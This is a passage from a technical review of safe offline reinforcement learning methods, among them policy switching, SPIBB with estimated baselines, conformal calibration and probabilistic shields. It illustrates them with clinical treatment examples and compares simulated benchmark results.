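Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave training unchanged and add the fallback only when the policy is in use. They train an ordinary reinforcement learning policy with ten value networks, called critics, and separately train a policy to imitate the log. At each step, both policies propose an action. The system takes the reinforcement learning action if

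median Q(s, a_RL) − f · σ(s, a_RL) ≥ median Q(s, a_imitation)

where σ is the standard deviation across the critics. If the medians are 0.75 and 0.52 and f = 2, the system takes the reinforcement learning action at σ = 0.10, where its score is 0.55, but imitates at σ = 0.15, where it is 0.45.

The penalty's strength f is larger when the logged trajectories have similar total rewards, which the researchers take as a sign that the log covers few kinds of behaviour. This is a rough measure, because very different treatments can lead to equally good results. For maze tasks that give a reward only at the goal, they used the spread of trajectory lengths instead and retuned the formula.

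These five results on D4RL tasks show the range:

| Dataset | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitation alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed experience | 99.3 | 26.6 | 99.7 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 75.5 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 26.7 | 108.2 | 105.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 5.3 | 110.6 | 37.8 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 2.7 | 0 | 71 |

On the medium maze, switching solved a task that neither policy could solve alone. It had the second-best average rank among nine methods on the robot tasks and among eight on the mazes. For safe policy improvement, the comparison with imitation matters more than these ranks. Switching scored below imitation on two of the twelve robot datasets, both with expert data. The gap was small on Walker2d and very large on Hopper. Neggatu and colleagues attribute the Hopper result to the narrow log, which made the critics overconfident about actions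 outside the data. Failing on expert data is a serious weakness because a fallback is most valuable when the logged behaviour is already good.

### Why good steps need not make a good trajectory

The switching rule compares two actions in the current state, but the critics' value estimates assume that the reinforcement learning policy will choose all later actions. The imitation policy may choose some of them.

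The earlier choice between an operation and a transfer to the four-action state shows how this can fail even if every median estimate is correct. The reinforcement learning policy would always choose B after a transfer, so the critics value the transfer at 0.60 and the operation at 0.54. If the critics agree on these values, the system always picks the transfer. After the transfer, however, they may disagree strongly about B. With a penalty of 0.45, B's score falls to 0.15, below the value of every action, so the imitation policy takes over and earns 0.502. The behaviour policy, which chooses the operation and the transfer equally often, earns 0.521, so the combined system does worse than the policy it was meant to improve on.

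DPRL avoids this by testing actions against values under π_b. Neggatu and colleagues leave performance guarantees to future work.

Long trajectories also make the system more likely to leave the logged states. If each step has a 1% chance of leading outside them, the chance of this happening within 100 steps is 63%. The imitation policy is unreliable there because it has no examples to imitate. A human doctor may still know what to do, so imitating a doctor is a weaker fallback than deferring to one. Neggatu and colleagues link their weaker maze results partly to trajectory length.

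Actions that are each ordinary can also lead to a state the log doesn't contain. Raising a dose once may be routine, but five increases in a row can produce a total that no logged patient received. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore constrains the whole trajectory. Its method learns which state-action pairs the log supports and limits how often the policy may go outside them over a chosen horizon. The limit applies in a model learned from the same log, so model errors can weaken it. Staying close to the data doesn't by itself make a policy better than π_b.

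### Can learned uncertainty be trusted?

An uncertainty estimate can rank states correctly and still be far too small. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured these two properties separately in an ensemble of five models that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's designers use the models' disagreement as a penalty in offline learning. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But only 4.6% of errors fell within the disagreement, compared with the 68% expected if it were a correctly sized standard deviation.

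The design is part of the cause. The five models share 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only about what the shared part represents. The system also feeds the average prediction back to all five after every step, which stops their differences from accumulating. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. Even for a single step from a correct starting state, the disagreement was about one-eighth of the error.

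A tuned penalty strength can make up for a constant error in scale, but in Singh's test the required correction grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Singh tested prediction models instead of value networks, on one robot and without training a policy, so the numbers won't carry over to deep-SPIBB or policy switching, but the distinction between ranking and scale will. A good ranking is enough to send the most uncertain tenth of cases to a doctor. The switching rule also needs the right scale, because it subtracts disagreement from a value.

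Conformal calibration is meant to correct the scale using data held out from training. Suppose a ward measures the model's error on 99 held-out cases and takes the 90th smallest error as its limit. A new case from the same source then has an error within this limit with probability at least 90%, whatever the shape of the error distribution. This requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive steps of one treatment are not exchangeable, so each case has to be a whole trajectory.

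Singh tried a related correction with a separate factor for each horizon. When it was fitted on nine of the ten available episodes and scored on the tenth, coverage within one standard deviation came close to the target. Coverage within two standard deviations was still only 84% at 100 steps instead of 95%, because large errors were too common. This is a serious shortcoming, since large errors are the ones a safe method most needs to account for. On episodes not used to train the models, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 checks.

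Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applied conformal calibration directly to value networks. UNIQ divides the ensemble's disagreement by a high quantile of |r + γV(s′) − V(s)| on held-out transitions and becomes more conservative where the result is large. Upadhyay says that this quantile is a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state. The quantile also measures only whether successive value estimates are consistent, so it can be small even when the estimates are wrong. If V is 0.2 too high at both s and s′ and γ = 0.95, the two errors almost cancel and change r + γV(s′) − V(s) by only 0.01.

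UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it extends. In a test with one random seed, removing the calibration lowered the score on one Hopper task from 59 to 16. Even with calibration, the penalty strength needed tuning. UNIQ scored 77 on one task and 14 on another with a fixed strength of 1, and Upadhyay chose the strength separately for each task.

Even a well-calibrated estimate applies only to the kind of data used to calibrate it. A fallback method calibrates on states that π_b visited and then deploys a policy that visits others. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this problem for controllers that change between episodes. A limit calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, so the method adds a margin for the difference between the two policies.

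Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calibrate the policy itself instead of relying on learned uncertainty. They cap the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to a safe policy's, then renormalise. They start from the safest cap and raise it step by step, using reweighted data from the safe policy to estimate the expected harm, and stop before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. Their theorem bounds the average harm for a finite sample, with an extra term that depends on how much the chosen cap changes when one data point is replaced.

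This comes closer to the assurance that safe policy improvement requires, but it covers harm averaged over cases and calibration samples, not harm to each patient. It also assumes that the distribution of situations is stable, whereas a treatment decision changes the patient's next state. A ward could define an entire course of treatment as one action, but that would bring back the long-horizon problem of importance sampling.

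## When the behaviour policy is unknown or unsafe

Falling back on π_b works only if the system can reproduce that policy and the policy is acceptable. A hospital usually can't reproduce its doctors' behaviour exactly, because its records show what they did but not how likely each choice was. If current practice regularly causes serious harm, returning to it is not safe in any ordinary sense.

### Estimating π_b from the log

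The simplest remedy for an unknown π_b is to count. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, gave SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB this estimate in place of the true policy:

```
π̂_b(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s)    if the log contains state s
π̂_b(a|s) = 1 / |A|          otherwise
```

Here n(s) is the number of logged visits to s and |A| is the number of actions. We already used this estimate for the four-action state when we took π_b's probabilities to be the actions' shares of the log. With 100 visits, the shares are fairly reliable, and action A's 46% share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

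In a state with only one visit, the estimate gives the logged action a probability of 1. If π_b were the same there as in the four-action state, that action would be D in 10% of logs, and copying the estimate would earn 0.20 instead of 0.502. In 40% of logs it would be B, and copying would earn 0.60. The average over all logs is still 0.502, so within a single state, estimation makes the results more variable without lowering their mean. The harm shows up only in a measure of the worst runs.

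The uniform rule for unvisited states is riskier than it looks, because even a well-observed action can lead to a state that isn't in the log. If an outcome follows an action 5% of the time, about 36% of logs with 20 observations of that action won't contain the outcome. In the unvisited state, the estimated behaviour policy chooses uniformly at random among all the actions, including ones no doctor would consider.

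A known policy can have similar gaps. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simulated steel plant where a hand-written rule decided when to launch each ladle of metal. SPIBB raised the plant's output and reduced idle time. But the rule covered only the states it normally reached, so a small deviation could lead to a state where it gave no action to fall back on. The rule also depended on the time since the last launch, so the state had to include that time for SPIBB to copy the rule, even though the new policy might not have needed it. Adding such information can make the state space much larger.

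### What the estimate costs in the guarantee

Suppose a method guarantees a loss of at most ζ with probability 1 − δ when it knows π_b. Simão and colleagues' theorem says that with the estimate, the loss relative to the true π_b is at most

ζ + 2R_max/(1−γ) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. N is the number of logged trajectories, and δ′ is an extra chance of error that the user accepts for the estimate.

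The proof splits the comparison between the new policy and π_b into two parts. The new policy may be worse than the estimated policy, but the original guarantee limits this gap to ζ. The estimated policy may also be worse than π_b. Performance is the sum of each state-action pair's reward times its discounted number of visits, so the proof bounds this second gap by bounding how much the visits under the estimated policy and π_b can differ.

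On the five-by-five grid, with R_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, the added term is about 16 for 1,000 trajectories, although no policy there can earn more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. No choice of N∧ reduces it. Simão and colleagues point out that this is necessary, because otherwise a user with an empty log could pretend that an optimal policy had produced it and expect an improvement on that policy. Longer trajectories don't reduce the term either, because steps within a trajectory depend on each other.

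The proof has two weak steps. The first applies SPIBB's guarantee to π̂_b because π̂_b could have produced the log, but π̂_b was fitted to that log, so the log is not an independent sample of its behaviour. The second is the claim, made without a derivation, that this dependence can only bring the estimated policy's visits closer to the logged ones. Both steps are plausible, but the theorem is less firmly established than SPIBB's own.

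### Does estimation hurt the worst runs?

In their 2020 experiments, Simão and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states and behaviour policies whose performance was 90% of the way from random to optimal. Over 250,000 runs, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimate of the behaviour policy than with the true policy, and Soft-SPIBB also did better with the estimate. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that errors in the estimate sometimes make good actions more likely, and that the planner can avoid states where they make bad actions more likely.

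The worst runs were less reassuring because, with few trajectories, the 1% quantile (the level that 1% of runs fall below) was close to that of π̂_b itself, which was clearly below π_b. At around 100 trajectories, it was close to the result with the true policy. Simão later added results for weak behaviour policies, which were easy to improve on, but SPIBB's 1% quantile still dipped slightly on small logs.

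In the 2024 gridworld tests of Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, the estimate lowered SPIBB's CVaR. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Simão and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Random, 50 states | Grid, 100 states |
| Behaviour policy | Randomly generated, close to optimal | Optimal except in a few cells, where it takes the worst action 90% of the time |
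| N∧ | 7 | 20 |
| Trajectories per log | 10 to 2,000 | 10 to 500 |
| Measure of bad runs | 1% quantile | 5%-CVaR |

The threshold probably matters a lot. If the other 10% of choices in a careless cell go to the best action, SPIBB needs about 70 visits to the cell at N∧ = 7 before it can move probability to that action, and about 200 at N∧ = 20. Until then, it copies the action's probability from the estimated behaviour policy. With 10 visits, there is about a 35% chance that the best action never appears in the log, in which case the copied policy never takes it. Where the errors fall may matter too. Small errors spread over many states partly cancel, while an error in one of a few critical cells can ruin the whole trajectory. The measures also differ, since a quantile ignores how bad the runs below it are. Neither paper varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

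The disagreement shrinks further in the 2020 helicopter results, where estimation clearly hurt. Simão and colleagues compared a neural network trained to predict the logged action with an estimate based on pseudo-counts, using 1,000 logs of each size. The behaviour policy averaged 2.27, and SPIBB scored:

| Transitions | Policy SPIBB copied | Mean | 10% quantile | Runs better than π_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
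| 3,000 | True π_b | 2.85 | 2.36 | 93% |
| 3,000 | Neural network | 2.29 | 1.86 | 58% |
| 3,000 | Pseudo-counts | 2.23 | 1.73 | 51% |
| 10,000 | True π_b | 3.34 | 2.99 | 99% |
| 10,000 | Neural network | 2.97 | 2.61 | 97% |
| 10,000 | Pseudo-counts | 2.75 | 2.37 | 93% |

Soft-SPIBB lost less. With 3,000 transitions and either estimate, it still beat π_b in more than three quarters of runs. All these methods did far better than an ordinary deep Q-network, which almost never beat π_b. An estimated fallback is therefore much better than none, but with a small log it loses a good part of the protection SPIBB is meant to provide.

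### Logs from several decision-makers

A hospital's log usually mixes the decisions of many doctors, so π̂_b describes their average. This average is a reasonable reference if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. In that case, with enough data, following the pooled action frequencies gives the same expected return as the doctors achieve as a group. With discounting, this holds exactly only if the frequencies give less weight to later visits.

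A policy estimated from several doctors' pooled data can perform worse than the doctors themselves when the state omits something that each doctor keeps consistent over time. Suppose half the doctors give drug X on both days and half give drug Y on both days, and each course cures 70% of patients. Switching drugs midway cures only 50%. If the state on the second day doesn't include the first day's drug, the pooled policy switches half the time and cures 60%. Adding the earlier drug to the state solves the problem but leaves fewer observations per state.

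A policy that improves on the doctors' average can also leave some patients worse off. In the four-action state, suppose one senior doctor made 40 of the 100 decisions and always chose B. Her patients' true success rate is 0.60, the other patients' is 0.437, and the group's is 0.502. Π_b-SPIBB with N∧ = 20 has a success rate of 0.548, so if it replaces every doctor, the group does better but the senior doctor's patients do worse. Similarly, deferring cases to "current practice" matches the log only if the same mix of doctors receives them.

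The theorem for estimated policies assumes independent trajectories from one policy. A hospital's log meets this assumption if each patient is randomly assigned to a doctor from a fixed group, but not if the hospital introduced a new protocol partway through. If 900 trajectories follow the old protocol and 100 follow the new one, π̂_b mostly reflects the old protocol, and a policy that improves on π̂_b may still be worse than the current protocol. Splitting the log at the change and using only the later part gives the right reference, but leaves less data.

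Sharma and colleagues' Atari logs, which combine two players of different strength, don't test these problems. The simulation selected a player separately for each action, which amounts to following a single stochastic policy, whereas a doctor typically stays with a patient for many decisions.

### Falling back on a policy that did not produce the log

Sometimes the user knows a good fallback policy, but a different policy generated the logged data. SPIBB's proof doesn't cover this case. In their 2019 grid test, Laroche and colleagues used data from a uniformly random policy and kept the original baseline as the fallback. With the threshold N∧ set to 20, both versions of SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods in the worst 1% of runs. Bad runs appeared only when the threshold was low and the log was small.

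This mismatch is favourable because a random policy tries every action and, on a small grid, visits most of the states the baseline would reach. A log from a specialised ward that never treated the relevant patients would be a harder test. The fallback policy would also have to come from another source, because π̂_b would describe the ward's behaviour, not the policy the user trusts.

### Building a shield from the log

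A more accurate copy of π_b doesn't help if π_b itself is dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, May 2026) extends SPIBB with a shield, a filter that removes actions too likely to lead to harm. This shield estimates the risks from the log, whereas earlier ones mostly relied on a known model of the dangers.

The user must still supply the unsafe states, the goal states and a list of which transitions can occur. Only the transition probabilities are unknown. The method estimates each of them and adds a margin on both sides:

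η = √( log(2/δ_T) / (2n(s,a)) )

δ_T is the accepted chance of error for the whole model divided by the number of possible transitions. The result is an interval model, which should contain the true environment with the chosen confidence.

Suppose that action B in the four-action state can cause a severe reaction, which is the unsafe state, and the other actions can't. Every other ending counts as a goal. None of the 40 patients who received B had a reaction. There are nine possible transitions, three for B and two for each other action, so a total error of 0.1, as in the paper's experiments, gives a δ_T of 0.011 and a margin of 0.25 for B. The interval model therefore still allows B a reaction rate of up to 25%.

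This is why the list of possible transitions matters so much. If the user forgot that B can cause a reaction, the shield would treat the reaction as impossible, whatever its true rate. An engineer can often list every move a machine can make, but in medicine almost any deterioration can follow almost any treatment, so a realistic list would leave wide intervals everywhere.

For longer sequences, the method works out the worst-case probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state:

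```
Q_safe(s,a) = lowest value of Σ P(s′|s,a) · V_safe(s′)
              over all P within the intervals
V_safe(s)   = highest Q_safe(s,a) over the actions
V_safe      = 1 in goal states and 0 in unsafe states
```

An action passes if Q_safe(s,a) is above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk. Three of the paper's four benchmarks use θ = 0.2, so an action needs a value above 0.8. B's worst case is 0.75, so it fails, but it would pass after 65 uses without a reaction. The fourth benchmark uses θ = 0.01, at which B would need about 26,000 such uses.

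The margin formula is simple but loose for rare events. For 0 reactions in 40 cases, an exact binomial interval at the same confidence has an upper limit of 12% instead of 25%, so B would pass at θ = 0.2. The paper acknowledges that tighter intervals may be possible. Its experiments centre the intervals on a smoothed estimate that pulls the probabilities towards each other, but the margin formula is valid for the plain average, so the stated confidence doesn't strictly hold when counts are small.

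### The shielded behaviour policy

The shield sets the probability of each removed action to zero and divides the freed probability equally among the remaining actions. If it removes B, which had a probability of 40%, A rises to 59%, C to 17% and D to 23%. The success rate falls from 0.502 to 0.395, and C, which has only four observations, is chosen four times as often. Dividing the 40% in proportion to the old probabilities would give a success rate of 0.437.

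Shielded SPIBB adds every removed state-action pair to the bootstrapped set and copies the shielded policy's probabilities for every pair in that set, so a removed action keeps a probability of zero. It then improves the policy on the remaining pairs as usual. In the example with N∧ = 20, A is the only well-observed action left, so the policy stays at 0.395.

The best policy without B always chooses A and earns only 0.50, slightly less than π_b, so no method can avoid B and still match π_b's success rate. The improvement guarantee is therefore relative to the shielded policy, and the user has to check separately how much the shield reduces performance. The guarantee also has the mismatch problem described above, because the log came from the original π_b and not from the shielded policy now used as the reference.

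The shield guarantees, with high probability, that each permitted action can be followed by decisions that keep the total risk, including the action's own, to at most θ. This does not limit the risk of the whole policy, because the calculation leaves out risks already taken and assumes the safest possible decisions afterwards. For example, if θ = 0.2 and every decision offers an action with an immediate 19% risk, after which a harmless way to continue exists, the shield permits that action every time. A policy that takes such an action ten times in a row has an 88% probability of entering an unsafe state.

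### When no action passes

The safety theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. Where none does, the researchers allow the action closest to the threshold and any other action whose worst-case probability is within a small margin κ of that action's. If the best worst-case probability is 0.60 and κ = 0.05, they allow an action at 0.56 but not one at 0.50. This keeps the program running, but the theorem no longer applies.

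The right response depends on why no action met the safety limit. If the intervals are wide, more data or a tighter interval may help. If the state is dangerous, the policy should have avoided it earlier. The shield encourages this because the state's low V_safe lowers the scores of actions that lead there. In a hospital, deferring can still make sense because a clinician may know something that isn't in the record. But the alert should tell the clinician that no option met the safety limit, since a plain DEFER could suggest that the usual treatment is fine.

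### Shielded SPIBB in simulation

The researchers ran each method 1,000 times per setting on four benchmarks and reported the mean and the 1%-CVaR. The benchmarks were random environments with added traps, the Wet Chicken river, Frozen Lake (an icy grid with holes), and a simplified Pacman. Pacman was by far the largest, with the player crossing a seven-by-seven maze with two randomly moving ghosts. All methods estimated π_b from the log.

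On small logs, shielded SPIBB generally did better than ordinary SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs, usually with a larger gain in the worst runs. With enough data, the two performed about equally well. The difference was greatest in Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. Shielding also helped DUIPI, the variance-based penalty method.

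With little data in Frozen Lake, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, so they earned barely more than zero reward. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they fell into holes.

These tests suit a shield well. The behaviour policies chose actions at random half the time, and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken, so there were many dangerous actions to remove. The shielded methods also used information about which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible, which ordinary SPIBB did not use. No control gave SPIBB the same information, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the interval model. Because unsafe states always carried a negative reward, avoiding them also raised the score. No benchmark tested a conflict between reward and safety like the one over action B.

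The theorem probably explains little of the advantage on small logs. In the example, B needed 65 uses in a problem with nine possible transitions, and larger problems need more. Few actions in a short log are used that often, so the method must often have relied on the rule for states where no action passes.

More data can also make the shielded behaviour policy worse. As the intervals narrow, more actions pass at the same θ, and some of the old policy's riskier choices are allowed again. The researchers saw this decline in some benchmarks because they had chosen θ to work well on small logs. A user who retrains as the log grows should therefore reconsider θ each time.

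### Unsafe behaviour in continuous states

The shield needs a finite list of states. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) offer MoViL, an alternative for continuous states that needs only a log marking each safety violation, not a list of transitions. MoViL starts with the set of all states that are safe now, then repeatedly removes those from which the logged behaviour rarely leads to a state still in the set. The remaining set approximates the states from which a policy can stay safe indefinitely.

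MoViL falls back on only part of π_b. It discards logged trajectories with too many violations and imitates the best fifth of the rest by reward. When the imitated action fails a safety check, MoViL compares ten candidates (the original action and nine variations) and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The chosen action doesn't have to pass the check, so this step resembles the shield's rule for states where no action passes.

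MoViL stayed within the average cost limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. In the eight robot tasks, imitation alone earned the most reward but came close to the limit. Intervening only after a failed check, as the full method does, worked better than always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which reduced the reward considerably and still caused more violations.

The theorem behind MoViL assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, which is not true of patients. When results depend partly on chance, filtering trajectories by outcome can also retain a reckless decision that happened to end well. Wang and Zhang do not guarantee that the policy will improve on π_b, so a user would still have to compare the finished policy with current practice.

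## Comparing methods in simulated environments

Most of the evidence comparing SPIBB with competing methods comes from simulators, because a single log yields only one policy per method and researchers can use a simulator to train each method on thousands of logs.

### The standard protocol

Laroche and colleagues set out the procedure in 2019, and later papers follow it with small changes:

```
repeat many times:
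    generate an environment, or reuse a fixed one
    generate a behaviour policy π_b of the chosen quality
    for each dataset size:
        draw a log by running π_b in the environment
        for each method and each setting of its parameters:
            train a policy on the log
            record its performance in the true environment
for each method, setting and dataset size:
    report the mean and the CVaR of the recorded performances
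```

All methods train on the same logs, so none gets luckier data. On small problems, researchers know the true transition probabilities, so they can calculate a policy's performance exactly. On larger problems, they must estimate it from test runs, which adds noise. In the 2019 helicopter experiment, even the unchanged behaviour policy had a CVaR below its mean, purely because of measurement error.

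A method can have a good mean and still fail badly in rare runs, as in the four-action state, so ranking methods by their means can favour the wrong one. A method that earns 0.58 in 98.5% of runs and 0 in the rest has a higher mean than one that always earns 0.55, but its 1%-CVaR is 0.

Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, measured the standard error of the 1%-CVaR for 10,000 runs on Wet Chicken, where the behaviour policy π_b earns 29.8. The error reached 0.7 for Basic RL and some penalty methods, but was almost always below 0.2 for the SPIBB family. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* used 1,000 runs, which would make such errors about three times as large.

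The 2019 tests on small problems took a day on 100 processors. Each helicopter run took about an hour, so Laroche and colleagues did only 300 per setting. Precise estimates of the worst runs therefore come mainly from small problems.

### Varying the behaviour policy

A poor behaviour policy is easy to improve on, and a nearly optimal one is easy to damage. Laroche and colleagues therefore controlled its quality with a parameter η:

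ρ(π_b) = η ρ(π*) + (1 − η) ρ(π_u)

Here π* is the best policy and π_u chooses uniformly at random. They tested nine values of η from 0.1 to 0.9 and rescaled each result so that π_b scores 0 and the best policy scores 1:

normalised performance = (ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)) / (ρ(π*) − ρ(π_b))

How bad a normalised loss is depends on η. A policy that scores −0.5 is still 85% of the way from random to optimal performance when η = 0.9, but much worse than random when η = 0.1.

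The randomness of π_b also matters, because it determines which alternatives the log contains. In Wet Chicken, Scholl's behaviour policy steers to the middle of the river and paddles back there, but takes a random action with probability ε. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers its performance only from about 30 to 27, but raises the probability of each of the four alternative actions in a state from 2% to 10%. Observing one of them seven times then takes about 70 visits to the state instead of 350. Behaviour policies that perform similarly can therefore produce logs that support very different amounts of change to the policy.

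Randomness in the environment also affects the comparison. In another 2019 test, Laroche and colleagues varied the noise in the helicopter's movements. With less noise, the behaviour policy performed better and was harder for SPIBB-DQN to improve on.

### The 2019 benchmark

The benchmark compared SPIBB with Basic RL, High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), RaMDP and robust planning. Robust planning picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all plausible models of the environment.

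On the five-by-five grid, the learner starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite one. A move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% and backwards 5%. The behaviour policy earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions with logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, the methods did as follows:

| Method | Mean | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
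| Basic RL | Above π_b but far from optimal, and not steadily better with more data | Catastrophic, sometimes even on very large logs |
| HCPI | More cautious than Basic RL on small logs, slightly better on large ones | Nearly safe |
| Robust planning | Below Basic RL | Too low to appear on the chart |
| RaMDP | Joint best | Below π_b on small logs |
| Π_b-SPIBB | Close behind the best | Slightly behind Π≤b-SPIBB |
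| Π≤b-SPIBB | Joint best | Above π_b |

Robust planning learned policies that stayed in the centre of the grid, where the log had the most data, instead of heading for the goal. RaMDP had an excellent mean but produced some very bad policies, which shows why the protocol needs the CVaR. SPIBB was more conservative with N∧ = 20 but still came close to the optimum on large logs.

SPIBB's competitors did worse when a uniformly random policy collected the data. RaMDP no longer outperformed Basic RL, and HCPI had more trouble improving on the baseline, probably because a trajectory of random actions rarely matches the candidate policy.

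In the second set of tests, the researchers generated a new environment for each run, with four actions per state and four possible next states per action. The main text says there were 50 states and the appendix says 25, but the researchers found that the size made little difference in preliminary tests. The only reward comes from reaching a goal state, which they placed where it was hardest to reach. The best policy reaches it in about ten steps.

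At η = 0.1, SPIBB was too cautious. Basic RL and RaMDP had the best means and the best worst runs, and SPIBB caught up only on larger logs. A nearly random behaviour policy tries each of the four actions in about a quarter of visits, so a state needs about 40 visits before every action reaches a threshold of 10. Until then, SPIBB copies at least some of that policy's probabilities, which has little benefit when the policy is poor.

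At η = 0.9, Π≤b-SPIBB had the best mean performance, followed by RaMDP and Π_b-SPIBB, with Basic RL close behind. The differences were much larger in the worst 1% of runs, where only the SPIBB variants were safe. RaMDP was unsafe in many conditions, mainly when the behaviour policy was good or the log was small. SPIBB's main advantage was therefore that it prevented rare failures when the behaviour policy was already good.

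### The 2022 comparison

Scholl and colleagues compared more methods in 2022, with 10,000 runs each on random environments at η = 0.9 and on Wet Chicken. They added the Soft-SPIBB variants, DUIPI and R-MIN. R-MIN assigns the lowest possible value to every state-action pair with N∧ or fewer observations, much as PQI does. These are the rankings, with details from Scholl's thesis:

| Method | Random environments | Wet Chicken |
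|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | Best mean, with DUIPI, from 50 trajectories; poor worst runs on small logs | Best mean; weak worst runs |
| DUIPI | Best mean, with RaMDP, from 50 trajectories; poor worst runs below 100 trajectories, best above | One of the lowest means |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Next-best mean, with Basic RL; best worst runs in the SPIBB family | Best worst runs |
| Approx- and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Slightly behind Lower-Approx | Slightly behind Lower-Approx |
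| Π_b- and Π≤b-SPIBB | Low means; good worst runs on small logs | Good worst runs, but behind the soft variants |
| R-MIN | Poor on small logs; its mean later catches up | Very poor mean on small logs, then much better |
| Basic RL | Good mean; worst CVaR of all | Low mean; CVaR too low for the chart |

On the random environments, the best method depends on the number of logged trajectories. A user who wants to avoid bad runs would choose Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB with 20 trajectories and DUIPI with several hundred. For mean performance alone, RaMDP or DUIPI is better from about 50 trajectories. This advice doesn't apply to Wet Chicken, because DUIPI did much worse there with the setting used.

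Scholl also tested a version of Soft-SPIBB that stops after one update, so a safety theorem applies to it. On the random environments, its 1%-CVaR never exceeded the behaviour policy's performance.

Scholl drew a million random deterministic policies for Wet Chicken and for one random environment. Good and bad policies were about equally common in the random environment, but most were poor in Wet Chicken, where the rule behind π_b already beat a large majority of them. An arbitrary change to the policy is therefore more likely to reduce performance in Wet Chicken, which makes it a useful second test.

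### A behaviour policy built from the answer

In the 2019 test, SPIBB improved on the behaviour policy π_b more on average than Basic RL did at η = 0.9, but in the 2022 test Basic RL had the higher mean. Both tests used a threshold of 10. A change to the random environments may partly explain the reversal.

To build each behaviour policy, Laroche and colleagues started with a policy that favours actions with higher optimal values, then repeatedly moved 10 percentage points of probability from the best action in a random state to another action. The most common action in the log was therefore often the best one. Scholl points out that a program could do very well in such a test just by always choosing the most common action. The construction also suits Π≤b-SPIBB, which benefits when rare actions are bad.

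The 2022 comparison turned an ordinary state into a second goal after constructing the behaviour policy, π_b. Because π_b was constructed without this goal, reaching it may require actions that are rare in the log. SPIBB can't make such actions more likely until their counts reach the threshold, but Basic RL can. No experiment isolated this effect, and the methods' settings also differed. Scholl replaced the second goal's reward with a penalty of −1 and found very similar results.

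### Tuning with the true environment

In both comparisons, each method's settings were chosen by measuring performance in the true environment, which a hospital can't do. Choosing settings this way most helps methods that work only within a narrow range of settings.

RaMDP was sensitive to small changes in its penalty strength, κ. Laroche and colleagues tried 21 values from 0.0001 to 100. On the grid, κ = 0.003 worked very well, but κ = 0.002 gave almost the same results as Basic RL, and κ = 0.004 made the learner avoid the goal. By their calculation, the theory behind RaMDP would require a κ of about 100. In the helicopter test, RaMDP performed worse than the behaviour policy at every value they tried.

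Scholl and colleagues chose κ = 0.05 for the random environments and κ = 2 for Wet Chicken. The larger rewards in Wet Chicken explain part of this difference. SPIBB's best values for its count threshold, N∧, were much closer together, at 10 and 7, and a count threshold doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. A user without a simulator would therefore be more likely to choose a workable N∧ than a workable κ.

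The 2019 tests may also have been unfair to RaMDP. On the random environments, they set its penalty to 0.003, the grid's best value, while the value chosen for the 2022 comparison was about 17 times as large. The weaker penalty may have caused some of RaMDP's bad runs in 2019, but its worst runs on small logs were still poor in 2022, so better tuning did not remove the problem.

### A confidence test without confidence

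HCPI's tuned setting of δ = 0.9 is a more serious problem. Laroche and colleagues chose it as a compromise because δ = 1, which requires no confidence, gave the best mean performance but was very unsafe on small logs.

The t-test they used computes

lower bound = estimate − t × standard error

where t is the (1 − δ) quantile of Student's t distribution. At δ = 0.9, t is about −1.3, so the "lower bound" is higher than the estimate. It also rises with the standard error, which means that the test rewards uncertainty.

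Suppose the ward has 80 test visits with the usual proportions and uses this test to choose between π_b and "always C":

| δ | Bound for π_b | Bound for "always C" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | −0.05 | π_b |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.37 | Always C |

At δ = 0.9, the ward would switch to a treatment with a true success rate of 0.30, and the bound of 1.37 is above the maximum possible success rate of 1. A high confidence level therefore can't explain HCPI's nearly safe results on the grid. They may have come from mixing the new policy with π_b, or from long trajectories that rarely matched the new policy, leaving its estimated performance close to zero.

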